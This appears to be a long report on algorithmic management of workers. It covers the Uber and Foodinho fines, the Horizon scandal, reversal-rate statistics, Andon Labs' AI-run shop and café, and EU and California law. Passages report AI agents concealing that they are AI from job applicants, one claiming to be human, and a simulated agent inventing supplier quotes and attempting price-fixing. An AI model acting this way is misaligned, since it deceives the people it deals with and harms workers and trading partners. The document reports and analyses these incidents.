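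A third dispute with Uber began in France in 2020, when a human rights group complained to the data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, which has jurisdiction because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, fined the company almost €825 million. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement. A temporarily suspended driver could lose a week's income before anyone looked at the case. The fraud finding is consistent with the role of the two employees in Krakow, because it concerned temporary suspensions, while the four drivers had lost their accounts permanently.

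Uber has appealed against the fine. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago", and that the company now has human reviews, safeguards and a way to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The violations ran from 2018 to 2022, so the company changed its practice before the regulator ruled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published the number of drivers affected. The policy applied to any driver whose data crossed the threshold, not only to the 171 French drivers who complained.

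### Foodinho's two fines

Foodinho is the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. One of its programs scored riders to decide who could book shifts first, and another, called Jarvis, allocated orders. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million, partly because riders had no way to reach a human about either program's decisions, give their side or contest the result. The authority also ordered Foodinho to check regularly that the programs' results were fair and accurate (Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*).

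In October 2022, Sebastian Galassi, a rider for Foodinho, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence. An employee disabled his account so that nobody else could use it. The software required a reason from a list that did not include death, so the account's status read "other". The system then automatically sent Galassi a message about the deactivation. Foodinho said this was a mistake, that Galassi had broken no rule, and that it had no standard message for such a tragedy.

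Closing Galassi's account was a sensible decision. The message went out because the software registered the change in his status but had no way to record the reason. After newspapers reported it, the authority sent inspectors, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out their findings.

The inspectors learned that in 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 couriers had delivered at least one order since the start of that year, so the number of blocks must count some people more than once or include people who delivered nothing. Unlike a deactivation, a block usually requires the rider to do something, such as deposit the cash he has collected or renew a document, and staff lift it once he has done so.

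To deactivate an account, Foodinho suspended it and emailed the rider about a possible fraud or other problem. The rider had six days to reply. Staff read any explanation he sent and decided whether to restore or close the account, and they closed it if he didn't reply. The company stressed that both closing and restoring an account required a person. But a rider who spent those six days in hospital, or whose email went to the spam folder, would lose his account, and his record would look the same as that of a cheat who had no explanation to give.

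In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the standard messages about blocked and deactivated accounts did not tell riders they could contest the decision. QuotidianoPiù (2024) adds that the scoring and order-allocation systems still lacked the safeguards the law requires, more than three years after the first order.

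The second investigation supports the case for audits that don't wait for someone to appeal about a specific fault. The inspectors came because of one shocking message, then logged in to the platform and found a problem that concerned every rider who booked a shift. The investigation also shows that finding a fault in a central system may not be enough. An engineer could have added a "contest this decision" button in a few days, but Foodinho also needed staff to answer the people who pressed it.

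### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office scandal is included as a comparison because it is an unusually well-documented case of an institution believing a faulty record over many scattered workers. The record came from Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied. Unlike an AI manager, Horizon did not assign work or rate performance, and people decided whom to prosecute.

Subpostmasters run local branches as independent businesspeople, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. From 1999, branches recorded their transactions in the Horizon software, and its faults made some accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters could see that their cash did not match the figure on the screen, but they could not get the data to find out why. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double as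 she followed the helpline's instructions. Staff told her nobody else was having such problems. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Judges in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

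Subpostmasters with false shortfalls understandably thought they were the only ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Horizon creates a false shortfall at 60 of 12,000 branches in a year. A subpostmaster who knows ten others has a 95 percent chance that none of them is affected. The Post Office would receive all 60 disputes and could notice that a surprising number of respectable shopkeepers appeared to have started stealing.

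The subpostmasters began to find one another in 2009, after the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them. A group of 555 eventually sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in May 2024.

Many people took part in these cases, including investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jurors, but their involvement gave little protection while they relied on the same Horizon figures. Several kinds of bug affected different branches at different times. In all the victims' cases, the Post Office assumed that the record was right, which kept the errors from being corrected. Investigators looking for a common cause behind an AI manager's mistakes should therefore examine the review procedure as well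 as the software.

The evidence for the prediction about shared faults is otherwise mixed. The Houston, Uber and Foodinho cases all involved a rule or procedure that applied to many people. But nobody showed that a particular bug had produced a batch of wrong scores in Houston, or that the four Uber drivers were harmed by the same bad rule. Lawyers and regulators also prefer cases that affect many people, so scattered errors would be rare in their files even if they were common in practice.

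### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Surveys and appeal records seem to offer a more direct measure of error. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). So roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access to work over an unfounded accusation.

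Simet and Bacciarelli, writing for Human Rights Watch, don't give their sample size. Workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, which would raise the figure. Those who lost their accounts permanently may have left the industry and been harder to reach, which could raise or lower it. Some of the workers who were never cleared may also have done nothing wrong.

Platforms say they deactivate accounts to prevent fraud and misuse, such as a stranger working under someone else's account. This is a real problem, since passengers expect their driver to be the person in the photograph. Reversals alone don't prove that a company's appeals work, as the company might say, or that its decisions are careless, as its critics say.

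Suppose a platform deactivates 10,000 workers, 1,000 appeal and 800 win. Assume also that the reviewers always reach the right answer. The appeals then establish that 800 deactivations were wrong and 200 were right, but leave the other 9,000 unknown. If all of those were right, the share of wrong decisions is

800 / 10,000 = 8%

and if all of them were wrong, it is

(800 + 9,000) / 10,000 = 98%

The reversal rate of 80 percent is compatible with anything in between. The answer depends on how many wrongly deactivated workers appeal.

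| Share of wrongly deactivated workers who appeal | Wrong deactivations | Share of all deactivations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 8% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 16% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 80% |

If innocent workers are at least as likely to appeal as guilty ones, the share of wrong decisions can't exceed the reversal rate, and the range narrows to between 8 and 80 percent. This assumption seems plausible but could be false. A professional cheat with several accounts may know the appeals process well, while an honest newcomer may not appeal because she believes a message that the decision is final.

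Reviewers make mistakes too. The minimum rises from 8 to 9 percent if they wrongly rejected half of the 200 failed appeals, and falls if they restored some workers who had cheated to avoid an argument. A platform could also inflate its reversal rate by counting accounts that it restored because the worker did what it asked. For example, a Foodinho rider who gets his account back after depositing his cash may have been blocked correctly.

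A platform could estimate how many of its deactivations were wrong, at modest cost, by sampling those that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 400 of the 9,000 at random, contacts the workers and finds that 40 of the decisions were wrong. That suggests about 900 errors among the 9,000 and 1,700 in total. Allowing for chance, between about 14 and 20 percent of all deactivations would be wrong. Some workers won't answer, but the platform would still learn far more than it could from appeals alone.

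### Decisions that nobody announces

A sample of deactivations would still miss unannounced decisions, such as offering a worker fewer jobs or worse shifts.

The inspectors recorded how Foodinho's score worked. It covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform, with recent days counting for more. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45 percent of the score, customer ratings 33 percent, work during busy periods 17 percent and missed shifts 5 percent. The software rescaled each part so that the worst result in the city became 0 and the best became 5. If customer ratings in Florence ranged from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.2 received a 1.

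If the riders with ratings below 4.2 then leave the company, the rider with 4.2 becomes the lowest-rated in the city. Although she has done nothing differently, her 1 becomes a 0, and her total falls by a third of a point before the software stretches the total in the same way. The next time booking opens, at four o'clock on a Monday or Thursday, she may find the good shifts taken, but she receives no message about it. Even if she suspects her ratings, the app shows only how many thumbs up and down she has received, not which orders they came from. Foodinho said that a rider who disagreed could submit a general complaint.

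Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna, Italy, that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work for any reason, including illness or a strike. Many riders could lose out in this way, though each would probably notice only that they had a bad week.

Freelancers who find clients through websites such as Upwork have even less information. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a freelancer who gets no work can't see whether the cause is falling demand, clients' preferences, a change in her own profile or a change in how the platform ranks her. Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking each change in a worker's ranking or eligibility to its date, the type of job and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then distinguish the effect of the software from that of low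 demand.

A worker can rarely do this alone. Suppose a freelancer normally gets 20 invitations a month, and a software fault cuts the expected number to 14. If invitations arrive at random, an account without the fault will still get 14 or fewer in about one month in ten, so she can't conclude much from one such month. After three months at 14, she would have 42 invitations instead of the usual 60. Chance alone would produce a total that low only about one time in a hundred, but demand for her kind of work may have fallen.

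If the same fault affected 1,000 freelancers, they would together receive about 14,000 invitations a month instead of about 20,000, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 300. Anyone who could compare them with similar, unaffected freelancers would see the problem within a month. The platform already has the data to do this, and a union could do it too if enough members requested their records and pooled them. The Amsterdam court's ruling on file formats matters for such pooling, because it required Ola to supply certain data in a form that a computer can readily process and held that a PDF did not count.

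## Trials in which an AI agent is the boss

Outsiders needed courts and inspectors to learn how Uber and Foodinho treated their workers. The best-known trials of language-model agents as bosses are much smaller, and the company behind them wants people to read about them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, has put one agent in charge of a shop and another in charge of a café. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the shop a stunt that could also be a sign of what is coming. That seems fair, but the lab has published many embarrassing details about its agents' failures, which few employers do.

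### The shop and its manager

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, sells books, candles, prints and branded clothing. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line, the card and security cameras. Customers pick up a corded phone and tell Luna what they want to buy.

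*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board", presumably the people at Andon Labs.

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune reports that when the lab opened the shop, it wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and then added, "For now." Co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lab keeps formal authority over everything and tries to leave real authority to Luna.

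### Mistakes that reached the staff

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That may well be correct, but an applicant who would rather not answer to software can't act on that preference if she doesn't know she would be doing so. She also has no reason to ask which human she could call if something went wrong.

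The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise, apparently describing the same lapse, reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the second day. According to Moneywise, Luna also scheduled a member of the lab's staff for an early Sunday shift when that person wasn't due to work. Luna approved a seven-day working week that might have broken California labour law, for which Andon Labs, as the employer, would have been liable.

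According to the business magazine SUCCESS, Luna also reviewed camera footage of its staff and rewrote the staff handbook after seeing an employee look at a phone during a quiet hour. The magazine also reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, a difference of about $4,000 a year for a full-time worker. With so few employees, nobody can tell whether the pay gap was due to sex, experience or what each person asked for.

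In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised staff to. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent them contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs they had bought arrived broken.

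An adult shop worker has the judgement needed to take $20 for a mug. The employee knew what the customers wanted and could see the money, but had very little discretion.

### The dismissal, step by step

The dismissal was first reported on August 14, 2026, but 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's account, dates it to July. The most complete account of the steps comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises another outlet's report on the lab's own post.

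Six days before the worker was hired, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of the agent's working memory.

The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna logged six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Its policy called for a warning after three late arrivals within 30 days, which a few lines of ordinary code could have counted. The worker's third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. Even the six that Luna logged were twice the number needed for a warning, if they fell within 30 days.

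Barmann reports that the worker once asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the policy and proposed a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and other accounts call formal. A researcher then told Luna that the worker had already been through several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also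 offered the alternative of a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it (Pirate Wires, 2026).

Accounts disagree about who had warned the worker. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* report that Luna gave months of escalating warnings and extra training. But TechFeed reports that Luna and the café's agent had never issued a warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. A researcher also had to tell Luna about the warnings, which suggests that Luna hadn't given them. The Chinese summary offers the likely explanation that the lab's staff had held the talks in person. If so, humans had been doing part of the manager's job for some time, and Luna's records left out the fact that mattered most to its recommendation.

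### Who decided?

Andon Labs calls this the first known dismissal of a human by an AI boss, but acknowledges having to remind Luna to act. People at the lab noticed the problem, raised it with Luna in a rather leading question, supplied the fact that changed its answer, approved the result and told the worker. Luna wrote the rule and made the recommendation. If a human assistant had done only that much, most people would say the assistant's bosses had fired the worker.

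Even so, the recommendation varied between models. Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, but one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The lab later tried GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for agreeing with users, and it chose dismissal in only 20 percent of runs. So the choice of model could have decided whether this person kept the job, if the lab would have accepted a different answer. Three runs are too few to measure a model's tendencies precisely, since a model that recommends dismissal 80 percent of the time would still do so in all three runs about half the time.

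The sequence also shows how a firm could use an agent to justify a decision that its managers had already made. Luna first proposed a warning, then proposed dismissal after a person added some information. The information was relevant, and nothing suggests that it was false. But a manager who wanted to dismiss someone could keep adding unfavourable facts until the agent agreed, and then tell the worker that the AI had decided. The worker could then blame the AI for the manager's decision, which is the reverse of Elish's worry that people would take the blame for machines.

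Petersson thinks a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". That is plausible, because a shop that opens more than an hour late loses sales and a human owner would probably hear about it. But the lab had no human-managed shop for comparison, and plenty of human managers put off awkward conversations. Firing the worker sooner would not necessarily have been better for the worker either. A written warning after the third late arrival might have changed the worker's habits. Instead, Luna usually responded to lateness with "no worries", according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Someone who hears that often enough could reasonably conclude that the policy no longer applied.

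### The same case with 10,000 staff

Suppose a retailer puts an agent like Luna in charge of 10,000 people in small shops, and nobody watches it as closely as Andon Labs watched Luna. If the attendance policy drops out of the agent's memory, it doesn't warn staff, however late they arrive, and punctual staff cover for them. Customers who find a shop locked can complain, but the phone number on the door connects them to the agent.

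The company would eventually notice, perhaps from the sales figures. An obvious remedy is to automate the researcher's nudge, so that every month the software prompts the agent to find the policy and assess everyone who has broken it. In San Francisco, the agent's recommendation changed from a warning to dismissal when a lab employee said that earlier talks had failed. At the retailer, that information would come from a field in a personnel database. If the monthly check produced 300 cases and a faulty update wrongly marked 200 of those workers as having had a written warning, the agent could recommend dismissing all 200.

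At 20 minutes each, human review of 300 cases a month would take 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job. But a reviewer with only the agent's summary would see a clear policy, a count of late arrivals and a record of a previous warning, and she would have every reason to sign. If she phoned the workers, one after another would deny ever having had a warning, and by the fifth call she would probably suspect that the database was wrong. The lab's staff didn't need to make such calls, because they knew what had happened in the earlier talks.

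According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the lab runs its trials to expose safety problems "before they can cause widespread harm". But it has no plans to run one with thousands of staff. Its founders told the Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they did not want to build a chain of AI-run shops, and were running this one because "this future is coming regardless".

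### The café in Stockholm

The lab's second agent, Mona, runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Mona's early purchases included 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. According to the lab's post, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the baristas told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put the odder purchases on a shelf visible to customers and named it the "Hall of Shame".

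The baristas were able to correct their boss, and this worked better than anything the courier with the restricted account could have tried. They could write to it in ordinary language, explain a fact it lacked and get an answer within the conversation. They also risked little by mocking it in public. But the eggs had already arrived, and the purchase was obviously a mistake. A barista who suspected that Mona had given her fewer hours than a colleague would have found it much harder to make her case.

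According to Fortune, Petersson has also pointed out that the café passed an official labour inspection. That is an achievement for an agent dealing with another country's employment rules, and it suggests that software can handle much of an employer's paperwork. An inspection can establish that contracts and working hours are legal, but it is much less likely to uncover a bad decision about one person that broke no rule.

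### Bosses that say yes

Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to TechFeed. Luna granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money. In a larger team, someone else has to cover each absence, and a boss who agrees to every request will tend to favour whoever asks most often.

Luna was equally lenient when it looked for the dismissed worker's replacement. One applicant had missed the first interview and had changed jobs frequently, and Luna took the job changes as a sign of broad experience. Andon Labs replayed the decision on seven models, and all 21 runs recommended hiring the applicant. When the lab reminded the models what had gone wrong with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again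 recommended hiring them. The appointment fell through only because the lab insisted on at least one reference.

In Project Vend, an earlier trial that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a better model and better tools for tracking customers and stock, and extended the experiment to New York and London. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

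Claudius served customers and managed no employees, so Project Vend is only indirect evidence about AI bosses, but the parallel is worrying. An agent that can't tell who is writing to it might accept a resignation or a shift swap from somebody posing as a worker. An agent that believes whoever argues best will put workers who are shy or write in a second language at a disadvantage. After the first phase, Anthropic's researchers still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". They noted that such systems would not have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost, as Perrigo reported in 2025.

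### What a handful of employees can show

Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal. A trial that small can show that something is possible, such as an agent losing its own rules, and how it happened in detail, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Even the 27 late arrivals without a warning are weaker evidence than they look, because they involved only a few workers and, at the shop, a single lost handbook.

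The workers' opinions varied widely. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He was not upset about his colleague's dismissal, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and he worried more that the shop wasn't making money. Ynetnews reports that employees called answering to an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting". Some of them may have disliked the idea of an AI boss more than anything Luna did. All the workers had guaranteed pay from a human employer, so we can learn little from them about how people would feel if software alone controlled their income.

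The shop's finances are also inconclusive. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in about five months. (The Hustle reports a loss of $62,000, apparently mistaking the remaining balance for the loss.) Petersson suggests that lenient management and poor commercial judgement both contributed. But the rent is $7,500 a month, so if the shop paid it from this account, five months' rent would make up $37,500 of the $38,814 loss. A human running a new boutique with the same lease might have lost as much.

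### What better models would fix

Reports differ on which model Luna used. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. The lab may have switched models between the opening and the dismissal. AI has improved since then, so newer AI managers may not repeat all of Luna's mistakes.

Lost rotas and forgotten handbooks are the problems most likely to disappear. Better models with better memory should make fewer such errors, and firms can already store the rota in an ordinary database and have a simple program count late arrivals. Luna followed direct instructions but seldom began a disciplinary process unprompted. That passivity may also be temporary, since either training or a scheduled reminder could change it.

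AI agents have already become less gullible in at least one test. Gizmodo reports on a simulation by Andon Labs in which agents ran competing vending businesses. Claude Opus 5 made the most money, and scammers could not trick it into paying them. But it also invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers, and tried to fix prices with the other agents. Opus 4.8 had done worse in business than the older Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had removed some training in business skills and in resisting manipulation. Andon Labs thought the same training had encouraged dishonest dealing. If Luna was running on Opus 4.8, the removal of that training may explain some of its softness with staff, and a later model could easily be harder on them.

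Petersson expects this, and warned that developers are training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals" and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. A more capable Luna would have acted on the lateness weeks earlier. It might also have noticed that a worker with a sick child was costing the shop money, and found a lawful reason to fire her.

Even a perfect model would not solve some of the problems at Andon Market. The employee who couldn't sell a mug while the agent was offline lacked permission to do so without it. At a chain with 10,000 staff, a single outage could leave every shop in that position at once. The employer can fix this by deciding in advance what staff may do without the agent, such as take cash, send a sick colleague home or close early in a flood. Better models would also still lack the facts that people leave out of the record.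 Luna had no record of the talks with the late worker until somebody at the lab mentioned them, and a larger employer may have nobody who knows both what happened in the shop and what the agent has been told.

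## Laws that require a human decision

From July 2027, a new California law will ban employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee, which would cover a recommendation like Luna's. Andon Labs could probably comply without changing much, because its staff knew about the lateness first-hand before they approved the dismissal, but a company with 10,000 staff would find compliance harder. The European Union has passed stricter rules for couriers and drivers, but most member states have not yet put them into effect.

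### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which each member state has to write into its own national law, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed couriers as well as employees.

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so.

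Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, including the price of a single job. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply.

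These rules would have helped the courier whose account the software restricted at two in the morning. A person would have had to make the decision, and the courier would have known the reason before her lunch shift. She could have told the contact person about the entrance on the other street, although that person needs only the authority to discuss the decision, not to reverse it. The directive also doesn't require the platform to keep her account open during the review. If she earns €90 a day and works six days a week, a two-week review would cost her €1,080. She might later win compensation, but her rent would be due before then.

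The platform has two weeks from a worker's request to reply, but it must correct a decision that infringes her rights within two weeks of making it. If she requests a review ten days after the decision and the platform replies on day 24, it has met the first deadline but, if the decision infringed her rights, missed the second by ten days. The platform doesn't have to correct a harsh but lawful decision, so the worker might get only a clear explanation.

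Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

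A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company if their country hasn't implemented it, so a courier in Berlin still has few of these rights. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that implement directives late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, over a directive on whistleblowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive forbids countries from using it to justify reducing workers' protection.

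### The GDPR, the AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies in all member states. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

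In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may leave a decision entirely to a machine. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. If software alone closes a courier's account, she can currently argue that this wasn't necessary because the platform has a fraud team that could have decided. The proposal would remove that argument, though she could still demand human intervention afterwards.

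The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to evaluate their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or traits. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the Act mentions the danger of automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers and their representatives before using the system. The Act doesn't require a person to make the final decision, and it gives workers a right to have a decision explained but not reviewed. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027.

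The AI Act also doesn't cover a lot of ordinary software. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that 67 percent of American firms in the OECD's survey use software to sanction workers, compared with 4 percent in Europe, and that most of these tools are not AI. A fixed rule that issues a warning after the third late arrival could lead to a worker's dismissal without falling under the Act. Stan attributes the difference between America and Europe to the law. That is plausible, but American firms also use more of almost every other kind of management software.

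Aloisi and De Stefano point out a different gap in the GDPR, which is that a system can protect workers' privacy and still set unreasonable targets. They hope the Quality Jobs Act, a law the Commission is preparing, will give workers in conventional jobs rights similar to those in the Platform Work Directive. They want it to guarantee independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems, and keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors.

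The Commission had not published its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act by 7 December 2026. On that date, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the expected publication date and reported that unions were already calling for changes. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) describes the act's chapter on AI and algorithms in managing staff as one of the most important. Even a strong proposal could take years to help workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for countries to implement it, which most have just missed. At the same pace, the Quality Jobs Act would take effect in late 2031.

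### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, so its scope is broader than the AI Act's.

An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must direct a person to corroborate the output. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also give the employee a written notice that lists a person to contact and, on request, a description of the employee's data that the system used.

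California's legislators weakened the bill considerably before they passed it. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill once let workers sue for damages, covered deactivations, and entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final version replaces "worker" with "employee", so it probably doesn't protect most app drivers, whom California treats as independent contractors. It also requires only a description of the data instead of a copy. A warehouse picker might learn from a description that the software counted her idle time, while a copy would show twelve idle minutes at 10:14, when the conveyor belt jammed.

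Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, partly because it required employers to notify workers before using such systems. SmarterArticles quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. Under SB 947, an employee learns about the system only after it has contributed to a decision against her.

Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than many firms would spend on a careful investigation, but a court can also award punitive damages and order the employer to stop the violation. Once the state shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps the state because the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

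### Would the review work?

The experiments on reviewers suggest that a human check helps most when the reviewer has information the system lacks and has the time and authority to act on it. The table compares the four laws on these conditions, on whether reviewers can safely disagree with the system, and on whether correcting one mistake leads to correcting similar ones.

| Question | Platform Work Directive | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | SB 947 |
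|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer have information the system lacks? | Only if the worker supplies it | Only if the worker supplies it | Not required | Optional |
| Is there enough time? | "Sufficient" staff, but no minimum time | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Can the reviewer reverse the decision? | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes, before it takes effect |
| Is the reviewer protected when disagreeing? | Yes | No specific protection | No specific protection | Unclear |
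| Must the employer repair similar cases? | Future cases, and arguably past ones | No | Developers must fix faulty systems, but not past decisions | No |

The directive does best of the four and is the only one that clearly protects a reviewer who disagrees. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who help enforce it. A court might extend this protection to a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal, but the text doesn't mention reviewers.

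None of the laws sets a minimum review time per case, but regulators could easily estimate the time available by comparing the number of decisions with the number of reviewers. If a platform suspends 2,000 people a week and has five reviewers who each work 35 hours, they have about five minutes per case. That is hardly enough time to phone a courier, and too little to check details such as where a building's entrance is.

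Suppose the new apartment block led the software to flag 300 couriers, and one of them wins her review. The directive then requires the platform to take steps to prevent such decisions in future. A lawyer could argue that the platform must also correct the other 299 decisions, because the duty to correct a decision doesn't depend on a request. But the directive doesn't explicitly require the platform to look for those decisions, and most of the other couriers may never learn that she won.

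### Forty names and one signature

Suppose an AI system sends a warehouse supervisor the names of forty workers at four o'clock, and she has to sign their dismissals by five. She has 90 seconds for each person and signs them all. A law that covers decisions made "solely" by automated systems might not apply, because a human signed each dismissal, but a law that covers decisions made "primarily" by them could.

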